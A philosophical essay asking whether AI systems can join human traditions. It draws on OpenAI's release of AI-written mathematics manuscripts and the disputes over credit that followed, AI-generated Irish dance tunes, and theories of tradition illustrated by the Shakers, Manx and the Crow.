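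On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. They were written by a model it hadn't yet made public, which it had given roughly 4,000 problems. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard some problems are to solve even approximately. OpenAI consulted an independent panel of mathematicians about the release, but the panel hasn't endorsed the findings.

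OpenAI called the manuscripts "raw research data" and warned that some might contain errors. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a wrong sign, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The mistake ruined the central argument of one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others.

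Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the model's results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to have errors, possibly serious ones. Human mathematicians publish wrong proofs too, so a few errors don't show that the model isn't doing mathematics.

It is harder to tell how much the model did by itself. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, but it didn't release the prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

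### Deciding what to read

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of the manuscripts close to his specialty. He found seven relevant, and only one had a proof checked in Lean. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found it overwhelming just to go through the abstracts, which ran to about 40 pages.

Some mathematicians also disliked the writing. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten, a mathematician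 in Chile, was happier with how the papers he looked at cited other people.

Bauerschmidt's remark suggests that mathematicians do judge the worker, at least when deciding what to read. Nobody has time to check everything, and a familiar name is a reason to start reading. Outsiders can still be accepted. In 1913 the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy received a letter full of formulas, most without proofs, from Srinivasa Ramanujan, an unknown clerk in Madras. Other mathematicians had reportedly ignored similar letters, but Hardy studied this one closely and helped bring Ramanujan to Cambridge.

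Ramanujan could write only a limited number of letters, but OpenAI's model needed the equivalent of only about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing for an average result. A system that fast can use up the attention of all the mathematicians who might read and judge its work, as Hardy did for Ramanujan. The Association for Human Mathematics, which asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, called the release a demonstration of power, not scholarship. Michael Douglas, a mathematician at Harvard, said the day marked the start of "a new era".

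The association's complaint is mainly about how a company published its results. The complaint would be much weaker if the same model had produced one clear paper a month and answered questions about it, but we would still have to ask whether the model was a participant in the tradition.

Several mathematicians suggested that the model had posed some of the problems itself. They doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, because the problems were so specialised or went against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer when Scientific American asked about this, according to Infobae.

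If they are right, the model was doing something missing from the usual picture of mathematics, in which mathematicians start from definitions, state theorems and look for proofs. Thurston complained that this picture doesn't explain where the questions come from. Members of a tradition argue about which questions deserve an answer, and a system that produced good ones would contribute to that argument. But a program can produce questions just by altering old ones and keeping those it can solve. We would need to know why the model chose its questions before treating them as evidence that it cared about the answers.

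### Who answers for a proof?

In June 2026, a group of mathematicians and other scholars published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), a statement on how their field should use AI. It grew out of a conference in the Netherlands, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist in the group, told Scientific American that he had probably never seen so much debate over such a short text.

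The declaration gives credit and responsibility only to humans. When mathematicians use AI in published research, they alone remain responsible for the correctness of the arguments and for citing earlier work. Similarly, scientific journals generally refuse to list AI systems as authors because an author has to be answerable for the work. She replies to critics, corrects mistakes, withdraws the paper if she can't fix it, and loses her colleagues' trust if she cheats.

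Being listed as an author on a paper doesn't make someone a practitioner of science. In 1975 the physicist Jack Hetherington published a paper with his Siamese cat as co-author, under the name F. D. C. Willard, because he had written "we" throughout and didn't want to retype the paper. Only Hetherington could answer readers' questions about the work.

OpenAI agrees with part of the rule. It took responsibility for the correctness of its August results, which its staff had helped write up. But it argued that claiming human authorship of an entirely AI-generated proof would misrepresent both the system's contribution and human intellectual work. The declaration, by contrast, gives credit and responsibility to the same people.

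The organisers of Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, required an AI system to be the first author of every paper and also used AI reviewers. People still submitted the papers, though, and if one had turned out to be fraudulent, readers would presumably have complained to whoever had submitted it.

Mathematicians have already had to decide whom to complain to when an AI-generated proof appears to use their work without credit. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* covers two of OpenAI's August results. One concerns how tightly balls can fit together in spaces of a thousand dimensions or more. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University says the AI-generated proof depends on an argument from a paper he co-wrote in 2016 but presents it as original. He believes this points to research misconduct.

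The key step in the other result, which is in group theory, combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the later paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thinks that OpenAI's mathematicians tried to credit the ideas properly but that the company's publicity made the result sound newer than it was. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates.

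A more bitter dispute followed in September, when OpenAI published a claimed solution to one case of a famous problem about the equations that describe fluids. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this.

In both disputes the mathematicians reproached the company. They don't seem to have expected the model to feel ashamed, or to behave better because of their complaints. Fournier-Facio said that "OpenAI is now fully participating in high-level research", and concluded that it should meet the same academic standards as everyone else. Members of a tradition can reproach one another, so he was treating the company, not its model, as a member.

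Future systems could be more answerable for their work. A system might keep a record of everything it had published, reply to critics, and lose access to journals if it repeatedly failed to cite people. Models can already criticise proofs. When Lee asked ChatGPT about one of the most prominent October results, ChatGPT called it "a serious hallucination". But the chatbot might have given a different answer in another conversation, and it would have faced no consequences for being wrong.

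The declaration reflects the technology of May 2026, so parts of it might change if AI systems became more answerable. Ulrike Tillmann, a vice president of the International Mathematical Union, takes a stronger view, which even a fully answerable system could fail to satisfy. She wrote in her endorsement that mathematics "is, and should always remain, a profoundly human endeavour".

### Proofs that no person understands

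Lean can show that a proof's conclusion follows from its assumptions even if nobody understands the proof. Someone still has to check that the Lean version states the theorem people meant, and the Leiden Declaration warns that the translation into Lean can go wrong. Whether a proof that nobody understands continues the tradition of mathematics depends on what the tradition is for.

Thurston thought mathematics was for human understanding. One of his examples is the four-colour theorem, which says that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a massive computation, and their proof was controversial. Thurston believed the controversy arose because people also wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and that it had little to do with doubts about whether it was true. He compared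 these people to beginners who have a computer print the first 10,000 primes and then discover that they didn't really want the printout.

Thurston used the derivative, the basic idea of calculus, to explain what he meant by understanding. A student can learn that the derivative of x² is 2x and use the rule correctly for years. She can also think of a derivative as the slope of a curve, as a speed, or as what she would see by looking at the curve through an ever stronger microscope. Thurston remembered absorbing each of these ideas as something new and working hard to reconcile it with the others. The differences between these ideas tend to disappear when someone writes a formal definition.

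He also thought of understanding as something people share. Even if one person could prove every future theorem in a subject, he wrote, they would be wasted if nobody else learned them. Thurston later told a student online that mathematics "only exists in a living community of mathematicians", and that dehumanised mathematics would be more like computer code (reproduced in Carr, 2011, *On the purpose of doing mathematics*).

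On this view, a correct proof that nobody can follow is raw material, like the formulas in Ramanujan's letter. It extends the tradition if people later work out why the theorem is true. Otherwise, it adds no more to the tradition than the printout of primes. OpenAI says it will pay for workshops on understanding its model's results, which is roughly what Thurston would have recommended.

An engineer may not care about any of this, since she can use a theorem as soon as she knows it is true. Some mathematicians will also reasonably want to know whether a conjecture is true even if they will never see why. But Thurston's own theorems had helped to drive mathematicians out of the study of foliations, and a much larger supply of finished results could do the same in other subjects. The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in a Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) article about a summit at OpenAI's offices,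 sees a chance that "human expertise in mathematics is totally lost".

Thurston was defending his own way of working. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that he was answering Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised intuitive and speculative mathematics and used his work as an example. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn say that he describes the kind of understanding a teacher might want to give students. They add that he might get by with informal explanations because he is extraordinarily able, but should be careful about assuming the same of others. Gila Hanna and Brendan Larvor, in *As Thurston Says*, contrast his essay with the views of equally distinguished mathematicians whose work with digital technology gives a very different picture of the field.

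Many others share his view of the aim, however. Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, says that the primary goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, writes that we ultimately look to mathematics for understanding, not just for true statements. The Leiden Declaration lists understanding, clarity and judgement among the things mathematics produces, alongside results.

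*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) interprets Thurston in a way more favorable to AI. Mathematicians often start with a gut feeling about what is true and look for the proof afterwards. The paper calls this proof by "vibe" and says the question now is how to make it reliable. But Thurston didn't regard a feeling as a proof. He said he built clear mental models, thought the details through and searched for flaws. An AI system with excellent hunches would have only one of the abilities he described.

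None of these writers settles whether the understanding has to be human. Thurston italicised "people" when he wrote that people should understand mathematics. He was contrasting them with the computers of 1993, which were good at formal steps and bad at nearly everything else he cared about, and he didn't discuss a machine that could explain a proof.

Thurston's essay does suggest how to recognise understanding from the outside. Someone who understands a theorem can look at it in several ways, notice a weak point without checking every line, and adapt her explanation to her audience. At a workshop in 1980, Thurston could explain some parts of a proof to topologists in two minutes, while specialists in analysis needed an hour, though other parts were easier for the analysts. A machine that could do all this would do most of what he thought mathematicians do, whether or not it experienced anything.

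Dropping the word "human" from Thurston's circular definition might still change what counts as mathematics. The definition begins with the whole numbers and geometry, and adds whatever mathematicians study. As mathematicians get better at thinking about the subject, they invent new concepts that become part of it, so it grows in directions that suit human minds, which have a strong sense of space and movement and limited patience for long calculations.

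If AI systems also counted as mathematicians, the definition would still work, but mathematics might develop differently. A machine that could do long calculations easily would have less need for ideas that simplify them. After a few generations, AI systems could be working with concepts that no person would have wanted, and a mathematician might see their mathematics as an offshoot even if she accepted every theorem in it.

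### Machine-made jigs and reels

Players of Irish music supplied the data used to train AI tune generators. The Session, a website where musicians share tunes, stores them in ABC notation, a text format for melodies. *GANs & Reels* (2020) reports that this made it easy to find jigs and reels for training, and that Sturm and several other researchers trained their generators on the site's melodies.

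Sturm also helped find out what traditional musicians thought of such tunes. The Joint Conference on AI Music Creativity's *AI Music Generation Challenge 2020* was the first in a series of competitions. Entrants had to build systems that composed convincing double jigs, a common type of Irish dance tune. One aim was to find a meaningful way to evaluate musical AI. The standard was the 365 double jigs in a collection that Francis O'Neill published in 1907, and four experts in Irish traditional music judged the entries.

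The next competition was for the slängpolska, a Swedish dance tune. According to *The Ai Music Generation Challenge 2021*, five professional musicians who specialised in the style judged tunes from six systems. They first rejected any tune that was plagiarised or had the wrong metre or rhythm. A system that has learned from thousands of tunes can easily reproduce one of them, and an outsider might not notice.

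The 2022 competition returned to Irish music, this time with reels. Sturm (2023), in *The Ai Music Generation Challenge 2022*, reports that the judges awarded one tune first prize and two others a shared second prize. Researchers also entered systems that judged tunes and systems that generated titles. The judging system clearly outperformed two simpler programs, but people wrote better titles than the systems did.

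Expert players have given first prize to a machine-made reel, but it competed only against reels from other machines, which limits what the prize shows. The result does suggest that the judges could take such tunes seriously enough to rank them. A better test would mix new tunes by people and by machines without telling the judges which were which.

*Parsing Musical Structure to Enable Meaningful Variations* notes that The Session, a music community, has now banned AI-generated tunes. The community accepts new tunes composed by people, so the ban isn't directed at new music in general.

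The volume of machine tunes may be one reason for it. By 2020 Sturm's systems had produced hundreds of thousands of tunes, while a good player knows hundreds. If even a small share of the machine tunes went onto the site, a player looking for something to learn would have the same trouble Lozano-Robledo had with his 40 pages of abstracts.

Training AI systems on traditional tunes also raises the question of consent. *TunesFormer* (2023) describes a system trained on most of a collection of 216,284 Irish tunes from The Session and another site. The paper says that all the tunes are in the public domain and that this ensures "ethical and legal use". That claim is doubtful, because The Session includes recent compositions whose composers may still be alive. Even when nobody owns a tune, the people who typed it out for other players may not have wanted to help a machine make more.

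The same researchers removed the natural-language fields from the files before training. In ABC notation, those fields can name the tune, its composer and the player it came from. Thirteen Irish musicians then compared the system's tunes with ones from The Session, judging authenticity among other things. The researchers took authenticity to mean having the distinctive characteristics of Irish traditional music, which a listener can look for without knowing who a player learned the tune from.

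### Is a good tune enough?

There is a good argument that a tune written by a computer can become part of the Irish tradition. Nobody knows who composed many of the tunes Irish musicians play, and they also play polkas, which came from central Europe. If a tune with no known composer or a foreign origin can become traditional, it seems arbitrary to exclude one because a computer wrote it.

Sturm has tried to bring tunes generated by his AI systems into the tradition by playing them himself. *Tunes from the Ai Frontiers* (Sturm, 2020) describes how he was studying the Irish accordion "quite seriously" and planned to explore the systems' output over five years, publishing one tune each week with its origins, a transcription and a performance. If other players heard him play one of these tunes and liked it, they might learn it and pass it on, and after twenty years it would be as much a part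 of the repertory as any polka.

But those players would have learned the tune from Sturm. He chose it from a huge number of tunes, worked out how to play it and decided that it was worth other people's time. The program that generated it did none of this, so the tune could become traditional without the program taking part in the tradition.

Suppose instead that a fiddler brings a machine-made reel to her session and says she got it from an old man in Clare. The other players like it and play it for a year before she admits the truth. Every note is the same, but they would probably feel cheated, because they had thought they were keeping something for the old man. They might go on playing the reel because it is good, but they would stop telling beginners about him.

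Tune titles often record who a tune came from. Players know several tunes by the Galway fiddler Paddy Fahey simply as "Paddy Fahey's". A program can invent a plausible title, but if nobody taught the tune, the program can't name it after a teacher.

Other artistic communities also care about who did the work. In January 2026 the online music shop Bandcamp banned music that AI had generated "wholly or in substantial part". It would accept the same recording if a person had made it. Ars Technica's *Bandcamp bans purely AI-generated music from its platform* (2026) observes that AI models lack personhood and creative intent, but that people use AI tools to very different degrees, sometimes only to clean up a recording. Bandcamp therefore has to decide how much AI help a musician can use and still count as the music's maker.

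In a series of workshops that began in 2025, Indian artists asked image generators for Mughal miniatures, the small, detailed paintings of India's Mughal courts. *Beyond Bias* (Prasad, Singh and Simmons, 2026) reports that the systems produced symmetrical palaces and people in decorative clothing. The participants found these pictures ornate but generic, without the dense storytelling and layered symbolism of the originals.

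Participants could then train image generators on pictures they had chosen, and they went on to make miniatures of women protesting in New Delhi and riding bicycles. Better generators may already have fixed the first problem, since it is a fault in the work. The bicycles are more revealing because Mughal painters recorded the life of their own time, and the participants used the style to do the same. A generator could also have drawn a bicycle if asked, but it was the participants who had a reason to want it there.

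A mathematician can use a theorem without meeting whoever proved it, so an AI system can be very useful to mathematics without belonging to the tradition. But at a folk music session, playing with other people is a large part of what the music is for. A system that only sent in tunes would miss that part, however good the tunes were. A system that came every week, listened to the other players and taught them what it knew would have a better claim to belong, and someone who learned a reel from it might even name the tune after it.

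## When would a tradition have ended instead of passing to AI?

Irish players took up the polka in the nineteenth century and the Greek bouzouki in the 1960s, and hardly anyone thinks Irish music ended at either point. So AI players wouldn't necessarily end it by changing it. But some changes end a tradition, even if the sounds or movements stay the same. Later players might belong to the same tradition as earlier ones because they keep a fixed core of beliefs or acts, because an unbroken line of teachers and pupils connects them, or because they share the earlier players' purpose.

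### A fixed core

In *Sobre la tradición*, the political theorist Mark Bevir (2003) argues that attempts to define a tradition by a fixed core usually fail. For Irish music, such a core might include jigs, reels and learning by ear. A pupil can keep one of her teacher's ideas, change another and drop a third, and her own pupils can do the same, so a tradition can continue even if no single idea lasts throughout. A precise definition soon leaves out people who clearly belong, and broadening it to include everybody leaves it explaining very little.

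He also argues that no society can set a limit on what its members may come to believe. If an outsider could identify such a limit, she could describe it to the members, who could then cross it. For example, she could explain to a community of monarchists what a republic is, and they might become republicans. This shows that people can always change their beliefs, but not that they remain in the same tradition when they do.

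Bevir replaces the core with two kinds of connection. Each person must have influenced the next, though a "teacher" can be a parent, a friend or a writer they have read. The ideas must also fit together reasonably well. If historians found that Chinese Buddhists and American Indians had held beliefs like those of modern anarchists, the three groups still wouldn't form one tradition, because they hadn't influenced one another. Nobody has to intend to pass anything on, so his traditions are looser than Scheffler's custodial chain.

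On this view, historians choose which connections to trace according to what they want to explain. One historian could trace an AI system's reels to fiddlers in Clare, another to the engineers who trained it, and both could be right. Frohnen, in *Tradition, Habit, and Social Interaction*, complains that Bevir is interested mainly in tradition as a way of explaining things, not in tradition as such. A fiddler may want to know whose work she is continuing, and an explanation of how she came to play doesn't fully answer that.

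Members often believe that their tradition has a core. The Shakers, a Christian movement that reached America in 1774, live in celibate communities. The Los Angeles Times' *Vanishing Shakers Leave Lasting Legacy* reports that couples who wanted to marry left with a blessing, a sack of flour, a horse and $100. Letting them stay would have given the Shakers more members, but most Shakers presumably thought a community of married couples wouldn't be Shaker. In *Traditions and True Successors* (2013), the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben suggests that each tradition may set its own limits on how much its members can vary. He adds that members may disagree about those limits, and that the limits can change, because they are themselves beliefs that members hold.

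### An unbroken line

The last native speaker of Manx, the Gaelic language of the Isle of Man, was Ned Maddrell, who died in 1974. By then a small group of learners had travelled around the island to learn from elderly speakers, who had also been recorded. The learners later taught others, so the language was passed on without a break even though parents had stopped passing it on to their children.

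UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, listed Manx as extinct because it considered only native speakers. Its guidance dated the extinction to the death of Ned Maddrell, the last native speaker. PARADISEC, an Australian archive of endangered languages and music, pointed out that the guidance did not cover revival. The Irish Times (2022) reports that pupils at the Isle of Man's Manx-language primary school wrote to UNESCO in Manx to object, asking what language they were writing in if theirs was extinct. In 2009 UNESCO reclassified Manx as critically endangered.

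*Manx* (2009), a post on the website Wordorigins, argues that a language without native speakers loses its slang and idiom, its grammar gets simpler, and it becomes "a shell of what it once was". An unbroken line of teachers can indeed pass on less and less. But the pupils now chat in Manx in the playground, where new slang often starts. Their slang will differ from Maddrell's, just as English-speaking children's slang differs from their great-grandparents'.

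Ruben thinks a tradition stops existing when nobody practises it, but can exist again later. On his account, a later group belongs to the same tradition as an earlier one if its beliefs and practices are similar enough and the similarity is partly due to the earlier group's influence. That influence can come through a text. Many Protestants, for instance, claimed to be reviving the early Church after centuries of neglect.

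Members of a tradition may also disagree about whether it is still open to newcomers. The three eldresses who led the Shaker village at Canterbury, New Hampshire, closed the Shakers' covenant to new members in 1957, according to the Los Angeles Times. World Religions and Spirituality Project's *The Shakers Timeline* dates the refusal of converts to 1963 and adds that the village at Sabbathday Lake, Maine, went on accepting them. Bertha Lindsay, who later led the Shakers from Canterbury, didn't recognise the Maine newcomers as members. New members had to sign the covenant, which she kept locked in a safe.

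The last sister at Canterbury died in 1992. By 2017 the only Shakers left at Sabbathday Lake were June Carpenter and Arnold Hadd. Both had joined after the covenant closed, so by Lindsay's standard there are no Shakers today. Carpenter died in November 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Sister June Carpenter, one of the few remaining Shakers, dies in Maine* (2026) names Hadd and April Baxter, who joined in 2025, as the remaining full members and Mac Imes as a novice.

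Those three live as Shakers, and older Shakers at Sabbathday Lake taught Hadd how. It would be odd to say that the tradition ended because leaders in another village had closed membership. Their decision did matter at Canterbury, where nobody replaced the sisters who died.

### Continuity of purpose

Canterbury is now a museum, and so is the former Shaker village at Hancock, Massachusetts, which still has its farm and is opening new galleries. In *Hancock Shaker Village CEO on departure, legacy* (Landes, 2026), Carrie Holland, the museum's departing director, calls it a "cultural steward" of Shaker history and says she wants its exhibits to connect Shaker values with contemporary life. But the staff don't have to give up marriage or private property, as Shakers did. They preserve what Shakers made and did, but their purpose is different from the Shakers'.

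People can easily mistake a tradition's products for its purpose. Shakers are famous for their plain furniture, and Hadd told The Christian Century that it greatly annoys him when visitors take them for "a guild of furniture makers". A factory could keep making perfect Shaker chairs without carrying on the tradition Hadd is trying to continue.

The same work can serve either purpose. Carpenter, a trained librarian, came to Sabbathday Lake in 1988 for the opening of its library and volunteered to help with the catalogue. A year later she became a Shaker. She organised the village's records first as a curator, and later as a member of the community that had produced them. According to the Maine Secretary of State's *Maine Atlas*, nonprofit organisations will look after the village if the community dies out. They could keep every record where she put it, but nobody would say they had become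 Shakers.

A purpose can also become impossible. In *Radical Hope* (2006), the philosopher Jonathan Lear discusses the Crow, a people of the northern Great Plains. In battle, a Crow warrior could plant a special stick in the ground to mark a place from which he wouldn't retreat. Once the United States had confined the Crow to a reservation and ended war between tribes, no one could do this any more. A man could still push the stick into the ground, but he wouldn't be defying an enemy. Plenty Coups, a Crow chief, said of the time after the buffalo had gone, "After this nothing happened." Lear suggests Plenty Coups may have meant that the acts that made up a Crow life no longer made sense.

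The Crow had also held a Sun Dance, in which they prayed for help in taking revenge on an enemy. They gave it up around 1875. In 1941 they took up the dance again, but they learned it from the Shoshone, whose version had different steps and different purposes, such as healing. Whether this was the same tradition depends partly on how broadly its purpose is described. The purpose had changed if it was to get help with revenge, but it had lasted if it was to ask for sacred help with whatever the Crow most needed.

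The main weakness of using purpose as the test is that we can make nearly every tradition count as ended, or hardly any, by describing its purpose more narrowly or more broadly. We could try to choose the right description by asking what earlier members would have accepted. Similarly, one of the philosopher John Williams's conditions for being a thinker's true successor is that the earlier thinker would have developed more or less the same central ideas. Ruben replies that there is often no definite answer to whether they would have, because it depends on which of the earlier thinker's beliefs we hold fixed. For example, a piper from 1850 would perhaps have accepted AI players who perform only for one another if we hold fixed her love of the tunes, but not if we hold fixed her belief that music is for dancing in a neighbour's kitchen.

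Her guess matters less than what happened between her time and theirs. A purpose can change a great deal and still belong to the same tradition if people take it over from earlier members and revise it while trying to carry it on. The Crow of 1941 wanted to restore something their own people had lost, not just to dance, so they have a good claim to have continued the tradition even though they had to borrow the steps.

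### Three ways for AI to inherit Irish music

The three answers give different verdicts on AI successors. Take Irish dance music, with numbers invented for the purpose:

- **The archive.** The last player dies in 2200. She leaves 6,000 written tunes and recordings of 900 of them. In 2700 AI systems find this archive and learn to play everything in it.
- **The shared sessions.** In 2100, 50 AI systems start playing at sessions with 1,000 human players, who teach and correct them. The number of human players halves every ten years. After eighty years there are four humans and 400 AI players, and then the four humans die.
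- **The silent humans.** By 2150 people have stopped playing, though billions of them are alive. AI systems that learned only from recordings go on playing, and 20 million people listen to them every week. Three hundred former players are still alive.

To be more than curators, the systems must be able to value things and to treat a tradition's demands as reasons. Even if they can, they might not do so with this music.

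| Case | Fixed core | Unbroken line | Continuity of purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Archive | New generation | Offshoot, unless recordings count as teachers | New generation if they take up the old players' aim, curators if they only restore the old sound |
| Shared sessions | New generation | New generation | New generation, if the humans taught them to care about the music |
| Silent humans | New generation | Offshoot, unless recordings count as teachers | Curators if they only supply listeners, offshoot if they play for reasons of their own |

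The fixed core here is the tunes and their rhythms. It gives the same verdict each time, and it would give that verdict even if the systems were curators who happened to perform very well. This is a good reason not to rely on it. (Adding "learning by ear from another player" to the core would change the verdict on the archive, but only by bringing in the unbroken line.)

### The archive

On Ruben's account, the music could end in 2200 and begin again in 2700, even after such a long gap. The AI systems would have fewer ways to discover mistakes than the learners of Manx, who could ask an old woman whether they had a word right. If one in twenty of the written tunes has a serious mistake, 300 tunes are wrong. The recordings would expose about 45 of these mistakes, and the other 255 would probably go undetected.

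We could learn a lot about the systems' purpose from how they treat a suspicious passage. A curator would mark it as doubtful and leave it alone, while a participant might play it for a while and then either change it because it sounded wrong or come to like it. Human players have also misheard tunes and passed on their versions, some of which are probably better than the originals.

It would also matter whom the archive was for. If the last player had recorded the tunes for scholars, the systems would be using records meant for someone else. But if she had recorded them for anybody who would play them again, with instructions about bowing and stories about who taught her, the systems could accept something she had offered. They would then have a fair claim to be her successors, even after five centuries. If they used the tunes as raw material for music that no dancer could follow and no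 earlier player had aimed at, they would have started an offshoot.

### The shared sessions

The shared sessions give AI systems their best claim to have inherited the tradition. If the number of AI players grows at a steady rate, they become the majority after about thirty years, but the old tradition doesn't end on any particular evening. A new player in the sixtieth year might learn from an AI system that had learned from a woman born in 2050, who had learned from her uncle.

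This could still go wrong without the players noticing. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Memetic Capture* that people could come to work out what they value with AI instead of with each other. Culture influences what people want, so a gradual change of this kind may never feel like a loss. The last four players might sincerely say that the AI players had kept the music going, but by then they would have spent eighty years, or their whole lives, playing with AI systems, so their approval would be weaker evidence than that of players in the first decade.

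The paper offers a theory and doesn't measure what happens to any tradition's standards. Young human players also influence their elders' taste, and nobody takes that as evidence that the elders have lost their judgement. One check would be to hold some sessions without AI players and occasionally ask the people there what they thought of the sessions with AI players.

The reason for the decline in human players also matters. If people had lost interest, the AI players would have rescued the music. If people had stopped meeting because an AI partner was always available, the AI players would have helped to cause the loss. They might still be the next generation, because newcomers can belong to a tradition even if they treat its older members badly. Ruben distinguishes winning a struggle over an inheritance from having the better claim to it. His example is Stalin, who defeated Trotsky although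 Trotsky seems to have had the better claim to succeed Lenin.

Other facts would weaken the AI players' claim more directly:

- If all 400 were copies of one model and never learned separately, the session would be closer to having one very busy new member than 400.
- If the developer had trained them to play exactly as people did in 2100 and never to change anything, they would be doing a curator's job whether or not they cared about the music.
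- If the human players had always treated them as accompaniment and refused to teach them, they would have learned by listening in, and the line would be more doubtful.

The last four humans might also vote to admit no more AI players, much as the eldresses at Canterbury voted to admit no more members. The Shakers' experience suggests that such a vote wouldn't settle whether the players already there were carrying on the music, which is a separate question from who may admit members.

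### The silent humans

If people stop playing but are still alive, they can take the music up again. Suppose a girl in 2250 learns a reel from one of the AI systems and teaches it to her friends. Her only link to the old players would be the AI system and its recordings. Children who learn Manx are in a somewhat similar position, since no native speaker has taught any of them. If her friends kept playing, the tradition would have resumed, even if the AI systems had been only curators in the meantime.

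The people who revived the music might not want the systems' version. They could go back to the recordings from 2100 and argue that the systems had ruined the rhythm, and the systems could reply that they had been playing for a century without a break. On Ruben's account, a tradition can have several true successors at once. He regards the Roman Catholic and Greek Orthodox churches as equally true successors of the early Church. Irish music could also have two, even though both groups might deny it.

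The label "offshoot" or "curators" in the table would be wrong if the former players had handed the music over on purpose. The 300 who are still alive could spend their last years teaching the systems, as elderly Manx speakers taught learners. The systems would then have a line of teachers and a purpose to take over, making this case much more like the shared sessions. But if the players had stopped because they no longer saw any point in the music, the systems would need to find a point in it themselves. Keeping 20 million listeners happy could be one, although radio stations also do that.

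### How much change can a tradition absorb?

Human players are always changing things, so it would be unfair to demand that AI players change nothing. Suppose that every ten years human players drop 5% of their tunes, chosen at random, and replace them with new ones. After eighty years they would still play about two-thirds of the original tunes. If people had gone on playing from 2200 until 2700, they would still play only about 8% of the tunes from 2200, while the AI systems that found the archive could play all 6,000.

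The AI systems would be much more similar to the players of 2200, but the human players would have the better claim to be continuing their tradition, because they would have replaced the tunes a few at a time while trying to keep the music going. Bevir would accept their claim even if none of the original tunes survived, as long as each generation had started from what the last one taught it.

Ruben thinks similarity still matters, and that later groups can become too different from earlier ones to share a tradition with them. He compares faithfulness with memory, which fades over time. Each group may be faithful to the one before it, yet the latest may not be faithful to the earliest. He doubts that anything useful can be said in general about how similar two groups must be to belong to one tradition.

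AI players could reach that point very quickly. A group that meets once a week holds about 26,000 sessions in 500 years. AI systems that held 1,000 sessions a night would match that in 26 nights. If those sessions changed the music as much as human ones do, a piper who was away for a month could return to music she didn't recognise. The changes might all be good, but she and the other human players would have had no chance to try them out or object. In the shared sessions, this could make the AI players an offshoot instead of a new generation, because if they never waited for the humans, they would no longer be developing the music with them. This problem wouldn't arise in the archive case because there would be no human players.

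A better test than the amount of change is whether the players were trying to do better by what they had inherited. A new tune for an old kind of dance would pass, and so might a new kind of dance. Dropping reels because listeners clicked away after eight seconds probably wouldn't, and the same is true for a human band.

### Is this only a dispute about words?

People could agree about who taught whom and what the AI players cared about, and still argue about whether it was the same tradition. The argument might seem to be only about a label, in which case they could settle it by calling the human music "Irish" and the machine music "post-Irish".

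Ruben considers a similar solution to disputes over who are the true heirs of Islam or Athenian democracy. If the two sides meant different things by a word, they could use two words instead. He doubts that this explains the disputes, because people fight so fiercely over them. He thinks the two sides share the idea of belonging to a tradition, but the idea is vague about how much similarity and influence it requires. They may also disagree about which beliefs matter most. For instance, Orthodox Jews regard the divine origin of the Torah as central, and he says that non-Orthodox Jews don't.

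Vagueness explains why these disputes last so long. The dispute about AI matters because participants' reasons depend on the answer. Suppose the piper with the slow air is now seventy-five, has no human pupils left, and once promised her old neighbour that she would keep it going. She has time either to teach AI systems or to write notes for her recordings. If the systems would be a new generation, she has reason to teach them, argue with them and let them change the air. If they would be curators, careful notes would be more useful. If they would be founding an offshoot, she might wish them luck but keep looking for somebody to carry the air on as she promised.

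The piper promised her neighbour that she would keep his music going, which takes more than someone loving any tune at all. To know whether she has kept that promise, she has to decide what counts as the same music. A sceptic could say that she is responding to facts about the systems, such as whether they would care about his tunes, and that the words "same tradition" add nothing. This is partly right, since calling indifferent machines heirs would not make them so, but she also needs to know whether the music is still her neighbour's.

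The systems' reasons would also depend on whether they were continuing the tradition or had started an offshoot. Suppose the neighbour had asked that nobody ever play the tune for money. If the systems are his successors, his request gives them a reason to turn down a fee. If they are players of an offshoot, his request wasn't addressed to them, though they might still respect it as a polite visitor would.

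In borderline cases there may be no fact about whether the systems are heirs until somebody acts, and the piper could help settle the question. If she taught the systems the air on the same terms as she had learned it, and they accepted those terms, they would have a teacher and a purpose they had lacked. If she locked her recordings in a safe, as Lindsay did with the covenant, the systems might one day open it and play the air perfectly, but their claim to have inherited it from her would be weaker.
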